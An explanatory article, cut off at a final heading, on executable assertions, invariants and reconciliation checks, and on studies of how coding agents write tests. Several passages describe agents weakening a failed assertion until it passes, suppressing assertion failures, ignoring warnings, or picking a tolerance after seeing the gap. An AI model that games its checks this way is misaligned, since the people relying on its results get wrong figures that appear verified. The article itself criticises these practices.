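# Executable assertions, invariants and round-trip checks written by coding agents

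## What an executable check is and which errors it is for

An executable check is code that tests whether something a program has produced meets a required condition, and stops or flags the run if it doesn't. Programmers have written such checks since the 1970s, and coding agents now write them too. A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, writing code, running it and reading the results before writing more. The person who set the task often sees only the last output, so a mistake that nothing inside the loop catches tends to end up in the answer.

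The mistakes at issue are mostly silent errors: plausible but wrong results that arrive without any exception or warning. An invented case shows how easily one comes about. A shop asks an agent for its revenue by region. One table holds three orders, worth 100, 250 and 50. Another table gives each customer's region, but the customer who placed the 250 order appears in it twice, with an old address and a new one, both in the South. The agent joins the tables with pandas, the usual Python library for tabular data:

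```
joined = orders.merge(customers, on="customer_id")
revenue = joined.groupby("region")["amount"].sum()
```

The join matches the 250 order to both customer rows, so the order counts twice. The script outputs 500 for the South instead of 250, and 650 for total revenue instead of 400. It runs without crashing, and the figures have the right type and sign and a believable size.

Python raises an exception when it cannot carry out an operation, for instance because a column does not exist or a divisor is zero. Joining to a table with repeated keys raises no exception, because the operation is valid and sometimes intended. A run without exceptions therefore shows only that Python could carry out each step, not that the steps answer the question.

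*LLM-Based Invariant Testing for Software Functional Bugs* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for C and C++ libraries. Implementation bugs, such as mishandled memory, cause similar crashes or hangs across programs, and general-purpose tools can find them. Functional bugs come from wrong logic, and the program keeps running but returns output that differs from what its documentation specifies. Fuzzers, which feed a program mutated inputs and wait for a crash, are poorly suited to finding functional bugs. Yang, He and colleagues also note that a test suite without assertions easily gets a high pass rate and high code coverage while detecting nothing. An agent whose only evidence is that its script ran is in effect relying on such a test suite.

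### The basic terms

An executable assertion is a condition in code that stops or flags the run when it is false. One line would have caught the revenue error:

`assert joined["amount"].sum() == orders["amount"].sum()`

Here 650 does not equal 400, so Python halts with an `AssertionError`. In *Executable Assertions and Flight Software*, Mahmood, Andrews and McCluskey (1984) define an executable assertion as a logical statement about a program's variables or a block of code that is true if no error occurs during execution. Under this definition, the statement may also be true when an error does occur.

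A false pass is a check that passes although the result is wrong. For example, the eigenvalues of a square matrix (numbers that describe how the matrix stretches space) must add up to the sum of its diagonal, so `assert isclose(sum(eigs), A.trace())` is a quick check on a laborious calculation. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has eigenvalues 1 and 3, and its diagonal sums to 4. A broken routine that returned 0 and 4 would also satisfy the assertion.

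A false alarm occurs when a check fails on a correct result. `assert 0.1 + 0.2 == 0.3` fails in Python because binary floating point can't store these decimals exactly. The usual remedy is a tolerance. Mahmood and colleagues give a check for an aircraft's longitude that extrapolates from the two previous readings and accepts any new reading within K of the extrapolated value, roughly `assert abs(new - (2*prev - before)) <= K`. Someone has to choose K, and a larger K causes fewer false alarms but lets more wrong readings pass.

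An invariant is a condition that must hold at a given point in a program on every valid run. Yang and colleagues formally treat it as a pair, a true-or-false condition and a program location. For a decompression library, `assert bytes_consumed + bytes_left == input_size` should hold after every call, whatever the file contains.

A contract consists of the conditions that a function's inputs must meet (preconditions) and those that its outputs must meet (postconditions). *A Practical Approach to Programming With Assertions* (Rosenblum, 1995) uses the example of a function that returns the largest whole number not above the square root of x. In Python, its contract is `assert x >= 0` on entry and `assert y*y <= x < (y+1)*(y+1)` on exit. For x = 10, only y = 3 satisfies the exit condition, though the contract doesn't include a method for finding it. A failed precondition points to an error in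 the caller, and a failed postcondition points to one in the function.

An oracle is whatever decides whether an output is right. It can be an expected value, a property like those above, or a slower program that people already trust, as in `assert fast_sum(xs) == sum(xs)`. Good oracles are scarce. Yang and colleagues note that when a language model predicts an output and the test fails, a reader cannot tell whether the prediction or the program is wrong.

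### Stronger and weaker checks

Check A is stronger than check B if everything that passes A also passes B, but not the reverse. Suppose the right value of x is 5, and four checks are available:

```
assert x is not None
assert isinstance(x, Number)
assert isinstance(x, Number) and x > 0
assert x == 5
```

| Value of x | not null | is a number | is positive | equals 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `None` | fails | fails | fails | fails |
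| `"5"` (text) | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| -3 | passes | passes | fails | fails |
| 7 | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| 5 | passes | passes | passes | passes |

A silent error usually resembles the 7 in this table. The South's 500 is a non-null, positive number, so an agent could add assertions for all three properties to the revenue script and still not detect the duplicate.

By definition, a stronger check catches every wrong value that the weaker one catches. It also raises every false alarm that the weaker one raises, and may raise more. For example, if the agent expects 5 but the correct value is 6, `x == 5` rejects the correct value and `x > 0` accepts it. The strongest check is `assert False`, which rejects every value. In many pairs, neither check is stronger. For example, a check for odd numbers is neither stronger nor weaker than a check for positive numbers, because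 -3 is odd but not positive and 4 is positive but not odd.

Yang and colleagues' system, LISA, prompts a language model for invariants rather than exact outputs, which the model often gets wrong. They also criticise earlier generated tests for trivial oracles such as `assert(ptr != NULL)`, the C version of the first check above. LISA's invariants range from "this object is well formed" and "this field stays within its documented range" to relations between values across a call and promises in the documentation. Yang and colleagues say the relations and documented promises can detect silent logic errors. In a trial with 25 historical bugs put back into five libraries, LISA found nine more than CITYWALK, an earlier test generator that also uses a language model. The trial compared two whole systems, so the kind of assertion is only one possible cause of the difference.

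### In the run, beside it, or over all inputs

An assertion inside the program runs on the program's actual data, and its result applies only to that run. A test is separate from the program and uses inputs that somebody chose beforehand. In a textbook case that Yang and colleagues reproduce, a shop stocks ten bottles of shampoo, a customer buys five, and the test asserts that five remain. Another test has the customer ask for fifteen and asserts that the purchase fails. A test of the revenue script with a tidy three-row customer table would pass, because the problem is in the shop's real table. The assertion inside the script fails because it runs on that real table.

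A proof covers every input. Leino, in *Extended Static Checking*, describes the technique of translating a program into a logical formula that is valid only if the program is free of the chosen classes of error, then searching mechanically for counterexamples. Trying to prove that the joined total always equals the order total would fail quickly. A repeated customer is one counterexample. An order whose customer is missing from the table is another, since this join drops unmatched rows by default. The claim needs two preconditions:

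```
assert customers["customer_id"].is_unique
assert orders["customer_id"].isin(customers["customer_id"]).all()
```

An attempt at a proof can produce useful assertions even if it is abandoned. Finishing the proof establishes only the property that someone wrote down.

Agents often inspect their work by printing it instead. `print(joined["amount"].sum())` displays 650, which helps only if the agent remembers or recomputes the expected 400, compares the two and acts on the mismatch. An assertion does the comparison automatically. McCluskey and Andrews (1985), in *Development of a Flight Software Testing Methodology*, counted this among the main advantages of assertions: people spend less time judging outputs when violations are reported automatically, so they can run many more inputs. Printing still helps once a check has failed. Rosenblum's assertion tool for C let programmers attach a statement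 to each assertion that printed the offending values, and Python allows much the same with a message after the condition.

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) compares giving coding agents rules as text with compiling those rules into executable checks. The rules, such as "never use this build command", come from the instruction files for agents that many software repositories contain. Some of the checks intercept a forbidden command before it runs and return the rule to the agent. Across 300 repair tasks from 12 repositories, compliance with the rules was 88.3% with the checks, 67.0% when the agent had the rules only as text, and 50.3% when a language model was asked to review the work. These figures measure compliance with repository rules and don't show that agents with executable checks compute more correct results, though the mechanism is the same.

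### Where the idea comes from

Assertions began as a tool for proving programs correct. Rosenblum traces them to Robert Floyd's work on program verification in the 1960s, and to a 1975 conference on reliable software where several groups showed how to turn them into run-time checks. In one system, programmers wrote assertions as annotations in Fortran code and a preprocessor converted them into embedded tests. *Design of self-checking software* (1975) recommended including checks on data values and structures from the start of development, then keeping only the most cost-effective ones.

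Fault-tolerant computing also used checks to trigger recovery. Randell (1978), in *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance*, wanted systems to survive mistakes left in their design as well as occasional hardware failures. His recovery block runs a primary version of a routine and applies an acceptance test to the result. If the test fails, the system restores the earlier state and tries an alternative version.

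Mahmood, Andrews and McCluskey at Stanford tested assertions on the autopilot code of a commercial airliner to see whether they would find realistic errors. One person wrote the assertions and another independently planted errors. The initial assertions caught only 25% of the errors. These assertions were all in the last module, and most tested worst-case limits that many errors never exceeded. The autopilot's limiters, which clip values to a permitted range, also masked errors before the assertions could detect them. The group then rewrote the relevant code in Pascal and placed assertions at the output of every module and ahead of the limiters. These assertions detected 54 of 81 planted errors, or 66.6%. The 87% in the report's abstract is a hand estimate of what assertions throughout the code would have caught.

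McCluskey and Andrews also found that assertions near the end of the calculation, on variables that depend on many others, caught the most errors each. This seems slightly at odds with the failure of the initial set, which was all at the end. Both findings probably hold, because even a late assertion cannot detect an error whose effects a limiter has already removed.

The group had no specification, so they ran the autopilot on a simulator and recorded the normal values of its variables. The tool Daikon later automated much the same idea. It observes a program's runs and proposes likely invariants, which are conditions that held every time. These conditions describe what the program does, including any bugs. LISA, which uses Daikon, therefore drops any proposed invariant that contradicts the library's documentation.

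Eiffel made contracts part of a programming language. Its tutorial compares a function and its caller to a telephone company and a homeowner, because each side's obligation is the other's benefit. *Runtime consistency checking*, a textbook page, credits Bertrand Meyer's 1988 work with showing that the conditions in a contract could run as code, provided that evaluating them changes nothing in the program. Meyer's *Applying “Design by Contract”* presents carefully designed contracts as a way to reduce bugs in object-oriented software.

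*QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) describes a tool that removes the need to choose test inputs one by one. The programmer writes a property as an ordinary Haskell function, and the tool tries it on many random inputs. In Python, a property of sorting might be `assert len(sort(xs)) == len(xs)` for any list `xs`. Such a property-based test covers far more inputs than a handwritten test, but it does not prove that the property always holds.

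Rosenblum observed in 1995 that few programmers used assertions in practice. He blamed awkward tools and ignorance of which assertions find faults. Agents can write assertions with almost no effort, but the problem of knowing which ones find faults remains.

### Four steps at which checking can fail

An error can escape because no one wrote a check for it. The researchers estimated that assertions covering the rest of the code would have caught 17 of the 27 planted errors that escaped in the autopilot experiment. The agent's first version of the revenue script joins, sums and reports without checking anything.

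A check can exist and still miss the error, as `assert (revenue > 0).all()` does when the South's figure is 500. The other ten autopilot errors were also missed this way, though many of them had no effect on the computation. If a mode switches on when A or B or C is true, and A is true, the output is right despite a fault in B. The fault can affect the output only in a run where A is false.

An agent may carry on after a check fails. The code may suppress the failure, as in `except AssertionError: pass`, or the failure may only produce a warning that is easy to miss in a long log. For rules that need a model's judgement, Sharma's system issues warnings instead of blocking, because a false alarm would otherwise block good work, but the agent can ignore those warnings.

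Finally, an agent may respond to a failed check by altering it. Changing `==` to `>=` in the revenue assertion makes it pass, since 650 is at least 400, but the new check is weaker in the sense defined above. Loosening an assertion is sometimes correct. When one fails, LISA prompts its model up to five times to weaken, repair or remove it. LISA does this on a reference build of the library, which it assumes behaves correctly, so the assertion is more likely to be wrong than the library. An agent testing a script it has just written has no reference build, and the failed assertion may be its only evidence that the script is wrong.

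## The checks coding agents write when left to choose

Errors are most easily missed when no one has written a check for them, so it matters how often agents choose to write checks. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied this in 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real GitHub issues from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent must write a patch from the issue text and a copy of the project. The benchmark then runs its own tests to decide whether the patch resolves the issue.

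All the runs used mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold (the program that connects a model to its tools) that is minimal by design. It gives the model only a command line, and the standard prompt has one line of advice on testing: "Test edge cases to ensure your fix is robust." The model decides whether, when and how to test. Chen and colleagues took the best model from each of the six leading families on the benchmark's public leaderboard of 11 December 2025. They analysed 3,000 recorded runs with the standard prompt and added 2,000 runs with altered prompts.

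### How often agents write test files

The count covers new Python files with a test-like name, such as `test_fix.py`. The last two columns are averages over the solved issues where the model wrote at least one such file.

| Model | Issues solved | Issues with a new test file | Assertions per solved issue | Printed values per solved issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% | 83.6% | 5.1 | 20.0 |
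| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 62.0% | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8% | 2.4% | too few files | too few files |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 63.4% | 97.6% | 2.9 | 19.0 |
| MiniMax M2 | 61.0% | 98.6% | 7.4 | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 60.0% | 88.4% | 3.6 | 15.9 |

GPT-5.2 wrote a test file for only 12 of the 500 issues and came within three points of the top score. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote one for nearly every issue and solved 42 fewer issues than GPT-5.2. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence about the value of testing. Within a single model, the rate of writing test files was similar for solved and unsolved issues. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them for 84.9% of the issues it solved and 79.7% of those it didn't, and Kimi K2 Thinking for 97.5% and 97.8%.

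Agents ran their test files more often on issues they failed to solve (6.45 times per issue) than on issues they solved (4.82). The extra testing probably didn't cause the failures, since an agent stuck on a hard issue has more reason to rerun its tests, and Chen and colleagues make no causal claim. About a fifth of these runs ended with an error code, but some of those codes may have come from a missing package or another command in the same step rather than from a mistake the tests caught.

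The count also leaves out any check that isn't in a new test file. An agent can run the project's existing tests, or check something in a single command without saving a file:

`python -c "from shop import total; assert total([100, 250, 50]) == 400"`

So GPT-5.2's 2.4% is its rate of writing test files, and its rate of checking may be much higher.

### More printing than asserting

In the test files of the other five models, Chen and colleagues counted 44,196 statements that print a computed value and 8,796 assertions, about five to one. Prints outnumbered assertions for every model, on solved and unsolved issues alike. An invented test file in this style might look like this:

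```
result = slugify("Hello, World!")
print("Expected: hello-world")
print(result)
```

It contains one printed value and no assertion. The second line prints only fixed text, so the counting rule excludes it. The expected answer is in the file, but the code doesn't compare it with the printed value, so the model has to.

Between 70% and 78% of the prints showed a value, such as a function's result or an object's field. Another 19–25% reported an error or whether an operation had succeeded. Only 3–7% showed a length, shape or count. In the revenue script, printing a count would have revealed the error, since `print(len(joined))` displays 4 when there are only three orders.

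Printing may be no worse than asserting here, because an agent that has just opened an unfamiliar project often doesn't know what a function returns and so can't yet assert a value. Chen and colleagues accordingly link these files to understanding a program as well as testing it. But they counted statements in the files and did not trace which outputs led an agent to change its next edit.

### Four types of assertion

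Chen and colleagues sorted the assertions by their syntax into four types:

```
assert x is not None          # sanity
assert key in mapping         # property
assert 0 <= score <= 1        # relational
assert output == expected     # exact
```

A sanity check tests that a value exists, is true or has a certain type. A property check tests some feature of a value without specifying the value. A relational check accepts a range or an approximate match, or expects a particular exception. An exact check requires equality with one value or structure. When an assertion joined several conditions, as in `assert a > 0 and b == 1`, the classifier assigned the last of these types that matched, which is exact in this example. Such assertions made up only 1.8% of the total, and other ways of sorting them gave nearly the same shares.

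Depending on the model, exact checks made up 51.5–59.7% of assertions, property checks 17–23%, sanity checks 15–20%, and relational checks 3.5–9.2%. The contract for the whole-number square root and the tolerance check on an aircraft's longitude would both be relational checks. Bug reports may explain part of the pattern, since they usually give one input and its expected output, which translates directly into an equality.

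An exact check rejects every wrong value, provided the expected value is right. The expected value may come from the issue, the documentation or the model's own reasoning. It may also come from the program's current output, and then the assertion only records what the program already does. The exact type also includes two quite different checks:

```
assert slugify("A B") == "a-b"
assert joined["amount"].sum() == orders["amount"].sum()
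```

The `slugify` line compares a result with an answer the model supplied. The revenue line compares two computed figures, so nobody has to know the right total in advance. Both are equality checks, so the shares above don't show how often agents compare two computed figures.

### Asking for more test files, or fewer

Chen and colleagues then changed the prompts. They told GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one runnable test file per issue. For Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner, they removed the line about edge cases and told the models not to write new test files or scripts. They compared each run with the same model's original run on the same issue.

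| Model | New instruction | Issues where the model started or stopped as told | Solved, before and after | Newly solved / newly failed | 95% interval for the change, in percentage points | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | write tests | 93.2% | 359, 359 | 27 / 27 | -2.8 to +2.8 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | write tests | 36.8% | 371, 366 | 17 / 22 | -3.4 to +1.4 | -3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | don't write tests | 68.0% | 317, 304 | 43 / 56 | -6.4 to +1.2 | -49.0% |
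| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | don't write tests | 74.6% | 300, 291 | 48 / 57 | -5.8 to +2.2 | -32.9% |

None of the four changes in the number of solved issues is statistically significant. The test compares newly solved with newly failed issues, and in each row the two numbers are close enough that the difference could be due to chance. Token use changed substantially for three of the models. GPT-5.2 produced 19.8% more output tokens, and Kimi K2 Thinking used about half as many input tokens. Gemini 3 Pro's token use did not change significantly, and the model already wrote test files for most issues under the standard prompt.

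The experiment doesn't show that agents' checks are a waste of tokens. The instruction changed whether the model saved a test file, but a model told not to save one could still run the project's existing tests or check something in a single command. It mostly gave up print statements, which far outnumber assertions in these files. Nobody measured how agents perform when they can't check their work at all.

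The intervals are also consistent with a real loss. The lower end for Kimi K2 Thinking, -6.4 points, would mean 32 fewer solved issues out of 500, and Chen and colleagues state that the comparisons do not establish equal effectiveness. DeepSeek's results contain weak evidence of a loss. Among the 373 issues where it stopped writing test files, 49 went from solved to failed and 28 went the other way, a net loss of 21. On the remaining issues it gained 12. This breakdown is only suggestive, because the model's own behaviour determined which group each issue fell into.

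There was only one run per issue under each prompt, and some of the original runs used a different release of the scaffold or another route to the model, so Chen and colleagues don't attribute the differences to the prompt alone. The setting also matters, because a SWE-bench project comes with a test suite and an issue that describes what went wrong. The shop's revenue script has neither, so an agent that writes no check there has much less to test its work against.

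*Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026) presents DeskCheck, a scaffold that makes the model reason through the code step by step. The paper evaluates it on 731 problems from the harder benchmark SWE-bench Pro, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and two newer models, GPT-5.6-Luna and MiniMax-M3. Without running any tests that reproduce the bug, DeskCheck found on average 66% of the methods that needed changing. SWE-Doctor, a scaffold that ran 28 such tests per problem, found 23%, and mini-SWE-agent found 46%. Running many tests evidently doesn't guarantee that an agent finds the code that needs changing. But the scaffolds differ in many other ways, and results from a scaffold that prescribes tests don't show what a model would choose to write.

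### What agents put into pull requests

The test files in the SWE-bench runs are mostly scratch work, but tests in a pull request (a proposed change that a project's maintainers review before merging) can stay in the project for years. The AIDev dataset collects pull requests from five coding agents: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code.

*Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) examined agents' pull requests to the more popular projects in AIDev. The share that added or changed a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. Part of the rise came from a change in which agents were active. Devin made all the January pull requests, and its rate stayed near a third. Codex appeared only in May and made most of the July pull requests. Codex's own rate also rose, from 31% in May to 58% in July. The rate varied by task too,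 with Codex touching test files in 55% of its feature work and 8% of its documentation work.

Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, found a similar rate in 4,882 Java and Python pull requests from AIDev. Of those that changed program code, 49.6% also changed tests. They also ran the test suite with and without the agent's test changes for merged pull requests in projects they could build. The agents' tests raised the share of newly added lines that run during testing from 24.8% to 34.5% in Python and from 70.5% to 86.1% in Java, though the Java figures come from only 64 pull requests.

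Most pull requests contributed nothing to these gains. The test changes ran new lines that existing tests had missed in only 22.5% of the Python pull requests with test changes and 35.9% of the Java ones. For some of the Java changes, existing tests already ran every new line, so coverage could not improve. In Python, agents had usually added new tests, but these ran other code. Coverage was worst for error handling, where tests never ran 81.0% of the new Python lines inside blocks that catch exceptions.

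Tests without assertions can raise coverage too, so Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, searched for the assertions themselves. They studied 33,596 pull requests, also from AIDev, dating from December 2024 to July 2025. They combined the lines that a pull request added to each test file into one patch per file, then searched the resulting 86,156 patches for the assertion patterns of common testing tools.

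The study counted a patch as weak if it had no assertion, or only checks that a value exists, that a condition is true, that the code called some function, or that the output matches a saved copy. Strong patches compare values, or check errors, types or membership. These labels depend only on the form of the check, so `assert isinstance(x, Number)` counts as strong even though the South's wrong figure of 500 passes it. Overall, 80.2% of the patches were weak, but among newly created test files the strong share ranged from 18% for Codex to 67% for Claude Code.

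The figures for new files are safer because a patch to an existing file shows only part of the test. Suppose an agent points an old test at a newer data file. Minus marks the removed line, and plus the added one:

```
  def test_total():
-     orders = load("february.csv")
+     orders = load("march.csv")
      assert total(orders) == 400
```

The added line contains no assertion, so the classifier labels the patch weak, even though the test compares the total with an exact value. This mistake can't happen in a new file, because the patch is the entire file. The overall figure also depends heavily on Codex, which produced 65% of the pull requests and had the lowest strong share in new files.

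The automatic classifier agreed with human labels on 86.7% of a sample of 384 patches, and a strong label doesn't mean that the assertion tests the right thing. Strong assertions appeared in 18.2% of patches for new features and 25.6% of those for bug fixes. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026), which also uses AIDev, reports that 11.58% of assertions in agents' tests were ambiguous or impossible to classify, against 1.46% in human tests. Part of that gap may exist because the sorting tool recognised the style of human tests more easily.

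### How agents' tests compare with people's

*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these comparisons and has the most recent pull requests. It covers 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java projects, dated January 2025 to April 2026. In 18,375 of these, traces such as branch names or co-author lines show that a coding agent took part, nearly always Codex, Copilot or Claude Code. The researchers call these agent-supported, because developers worked on them too. Pull requests where agent use left no trace are counted as human.

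Across all projects together, 60.1% of agent-supported pull requests and 59.4% of human ones changed test code. Within a typical project, for changes of the same size, the figures are 55.0% and 45.8%. The gap nearly disappears when projects are combined because agents are more active in projects that test less. Any comparison that mixes projects can be misleading in this way, including the one in *Beyond Test Presence* if it doesn't hold the project fixed.

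New tests that contain assertions have about the same number of them in agent-supported pull requests (2.39 on average) as in human ones (2.36). In agent-supported pull requests, 6.4% of new test methods lacked any explicit check, compared with 10.6% in human ones. Part of this gap may arise because people more often move checks into helper functions, and the count includes only checks inside the test itself.

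The 6.4% figure and Banik's 80.2% measure different things. Milanese and colleagues look at complete new Java test methods and accept any assertion, as well as a check that the code called some function. Banik and colleagues look at added lines in many languages and count several kinds of assertion as weak. Reviewers had accepted all the Java pull requests, which are also newer on the whole, with 40% of the agent-supported ones merged in March and April 2026. Neither figure measures how many of the tests would catch a bug.

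*Testing with AI Agents* (2026) examined ten projects and found that the median agent-written test was 12 lines long and the median human one 11. Whole test suites can differ much more in size. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) compared suites by Claude, Cursor and Codex with human ones. For medium-sized projects, the human suites averaged 51 assertions, Codex's 82, and Claude's and Cursor's 255 each. The agents' suites also covered 86–94% of edge cases, against 49% for the human suites. These are finished suites, so the results don't predict how many checks the same agents write in the middle of other work.

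Agents and people differ most in what they do with existing tests. In a typical project, agent-supported pull requests are 7 to 10 percentage points more likely than human ones of the same size to add a new test, but 5 to 8 points less likely to modify an existing test and 1 to 4 points less likely to delete one. Milanese and colleagues suggest that adding a test requires understanding only the change at hand, whereas revising one requires working out what it was meant to check. Developers may also give agents the kind of task that calls for new tests.

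In a benchmark by Shang and colleagues, which Milanese and colleagues cite, Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode could repair tests that failed after a change. They did worst on tests that still passed but no longer checked the updated behaviour. Shang's group attributes this to the agents' reliance on failures as a signal, because outdated tests that pass don't produce one.

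## Reconciling totals, row counts and conserved quantities

The assertion that caught the shop's duplicated order is a reconciliation check, which calculates the same quantity in two ways and tests whether the results agree. To write one, an agent picks a quantity that a step must preserve, chooses two ways to calculate it and decides how far apart the results may be.

### What each step should preserve

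| Step | Check |
|---|---|
| Sort or reformat a table | `len(after) == len(before)` |
| Stack two tables | `len(both) == len(a) + len(b)` |
| Look up one value for each order | `len(joined) == len(orders)` |
| Split rows into kept and dropped | `len(kept) + len(dropped) == len(before)` |
| Add up amounts by group | `by_group.sum() == before["amount"].sum()` |

The last check catches a common surprise in pandas, which by default drops rows with a missing grouping key. If the shop's 50 order had no region, the regional figures would add up to 350 instead of 400, without any warning.

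The two routes must be able to disagree. Suppose an agent keeps the orders with a positive amount and drops the rest:

```
kept = orders[orders["amount"] > 0]
dropped = orders[orders["amount"] <= 0]
assert len(kept) + len(dropped) == len(orders)
```

An order with a missing amount satisfies neither the condition for `kept` nor the one for `dropped`, so the assertion fails and reveals the order. If the agent had defined `dropped` as everything not in `kept`, the two counts would always add up to the total and the assertion could never fail.

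Row counts can also agree because two errors cancel. Suppose the customer behind the 250 order appears twice in the customer table and the customer behind the 50 order is missing. The join returns three rows for three orders, so the row count passes, but the total is 600 instead of 400. Totals can also match despite an error, since duplicating a free order leaves the total at 400 but lowers the average order value. The earlier precondition that customer IDs are unique catches the repeated customer in both cases, whatever the order amounts.

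Bookkeeping rests on a reconciliation check. In double-entry bookkeeping, every transaction appears once as a debit and once as a credit, so all debits together must equal all credits. Here are a sale of 100.00 and a rent payment of 40.00, in cents:

```
ledger = [            # account, debit, credit
    ("cash",  10_000,      0),
    ("sales",      0, 10_000),
    ("rent",   4_000,      0),
    ("cash",       0,  4_000),
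]
assert sum(d for _, d, _ in ledger) == sum(c for _, _, c in ledger)
```

Both sides come to 14,000. If the last line is missing, the gap is 4,000, the amount of the missing entry. If someone enters that line as a debit, the gap is 8,000, twice the amount. A gap divisible by 9 often means swapped digits, such as 54 typed as 45. The size of a gap is a clue to its cause that a plain pass or fail doesn't provide. But the books still balance if someone records the rent under repairs, enters the sale twice in full or leaves it out entirely.

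### A doubled account in three layers

*DAComp* (Lei, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 210 data tasks, some of which ask an agent to build or modify a pipeline of SQL tables. The pipelines have three layers. Staging tables hold cleaned source data, intermediate tables combine that data, and marts hold the figures managers read. One published error case follows a single fault through all three layers.

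The staging table should have one current row per advertising account, but account A001 has two rows marked as most recent. The intermediate step joins the accounts to their campaign spending, and A001's 10,000 becomes 20,000. The mart then reports a company total of 35,000 instead of 25,000, and an average of 17,500 per account instead of 12,500. These figures imply a second account with a spend of 15,000. In pandas, with that account labelled A002, the case looks like this:

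```
accounts = pd.DataFrame({"account_id": ["A001", "A001", "A002"],
                         "is_most_recent": [True, True, True]})
stats = pd.DataFrame({"account_id": ["A001", "A002"],
                      "spend": [10_000, 15_000]})

current = accounts[accounts["is_most_recent"]]             # staging
joined = current.merge(stats, on="account_id")             # intermediate
by_account = joined.groupby("account_id")["spend"].sum()
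total = by_account.sum()                                   # mart
average = by_account.mean()
```

Several checks are possible at each layer:

| Layer | Check | Figures compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staging | `current["account_id"].is_unique` | 3 rows, 2 accounts | fails |
| Intermediate | `len(joined) == len(stats)` | 3 and 2 | fails |
| Intermediate | `by_account.sum() == stats["spend"].sum()` | 35,000 and 25,000 | fails |
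| Mart | `total == by_account.sum()` | 35,000 and 35,000 | passes |
| Mart | `average * len(by_account) == total` | 35,000 and 35,000 | passes |
| Mart | `total == stats["spend"].sum()` | 35,000 and 25,000 | fails |

The two checks that pass compare the mart with the intermediate table, which is already wrong, so they show only that the last step added up its inputs correctly. The final check in the table compares against the original spending and finds the 10,000 gap, but it doesn't show that the cause is two layers earlier. The uniqueness check fails where the fault occurs, before any figure is wrong.

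Inherited errors of this kind are common in DAComp. When GPT-5 built pipelines from scratch, the calculation error rate in the marts was 44.4%, with 40.5 points coming from errors in earlier tables and 4.0 from the marts' own logic. The split was much more even when GPT-5 modified existing pipelines, with 20.4 points from earlier tables and 12.7 from the marts' own logic. Lei and colleagues put duplicate "current" rows in their synthetic data as one of several traps, so the benchmark can't show how often real company tables contain them.

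DAComp's specifications also require agents to delete some invalid rows, such as those without a user ID. The row count should then fall, so an assertion that it stays the same would raise a false alarm. If the agent saves the rejected rows in a separate table, it can instead assert that the clean and rejected row counts add up to the raw row count.

### When the total is right and the accounts are wrong

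Suppose, in an invented variant of the case, that someone has removed the duplicate row, but a wrong entry in another table credits A001 with a 5,000 campaign that belongs to A002. The intermediate table shows 15,000 for A001 and 10,000 for A002. Both accounts are wrong, but every check in the table above passes. There are two rows for two accounts, the total is 25,000 and the average is 12,500. The smallest and largest values are also right, because the two accounts have exchanged figures.

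A total gives one equation for all the accounts together. With n accounts, n - 1 of them can have any value as long as the last one makes up the difference. The remedy is to compare at the level of detail that the reader will use:

```
expected = stats.groupby("account_id")["spend"].sum()
assert by_account.equals(expected)
```

This check is stronger than comparing totals, since the totals always match when every account matches. It fails here for both accounts. It would have passed if the agent had computed `expected` with the same faulty campaign table, because both figures would contain the same mistake. A statement from the advertising platform would be a better source for `expected`.

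Both routes can also share a bad input. Khurana (2026), in *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents*, traced 18 failures in a run of 105 scientific data tasks to placeholder values such as 9999.99, which data files use to mark a missing reading. Joining such a table to another preserves its sum, placeholders included, so a reconciliation check on the join would pass even though the average would be far too high.

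### How large a gap to allow

Checks on row counts, unique keys and amounts in whole cents need no tolerance. A check needs one when the two calculations it compares round at different points. For example, one calculation may round the tax on each order line to the cent before adding, while the other adds the unrounded taxes. Rounding changes each line by at most half a cent, so the totals over n lines can differ by at most n/2 cents.

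The actual gap is usually far smaller, because some lines round up and others down. If the errors are independent and spread evenly between -0.005 and 0.005, each has a standard deviation of 0.01/√12, or about 0.0029. The gap between the totals then has a standard deviation of about 0.0029√n.

| Lines | Largest possible gap | Three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 50.00 | 0.87 |
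| 1,000,000 | 5,000.00 | 8.66 |

A tolerance of 50 on 10,000 lines never raises a false alarm over rounding, but it would hide a lost order worth 40. A tolerance of 0.87 would catch the lost order, and it would raise a false alarm in about three runs per thousand if the rounding errors are independent, but often they aren't. For example, if all 10,000 lines are the same item with a tax of 0.084, each rounds to 0.08 and the total falls short by 40.

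No tolerance on the total can separate that harmless gap from a lost order worth 40. Checking the lines individually does, because each line has a known limit:

```
assert len(rounded) == len(exact)
assert ((rounded - exact).abs() <= 0.005 + 1e-9).all()
```

The tiny extra allowance covers rounding error in binary floating point. For 10,000 positive amounts that add up to 25,000, the usual bound on the error of the sum is about 0.00000003, so a gap of even one cent has some other cause.

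Even a small percentage tolerance can be very loose. In the DAComp case, one per cent of the company total is 250, enough to hide a small account completely. Rounding both figures before comparing them, as DAComp's scoring does with two decimals, also gives a slightly uneven tolerance. It treats 1.0049 and 1.0051 as different, although they are 0.0002 apart, and 1.0051 and 1.0149 as equal, although they are 0.0098 apart. An agent that chooses the tolerance after seeing the gap can make any check pass.

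### Checks that the surrounding system makes

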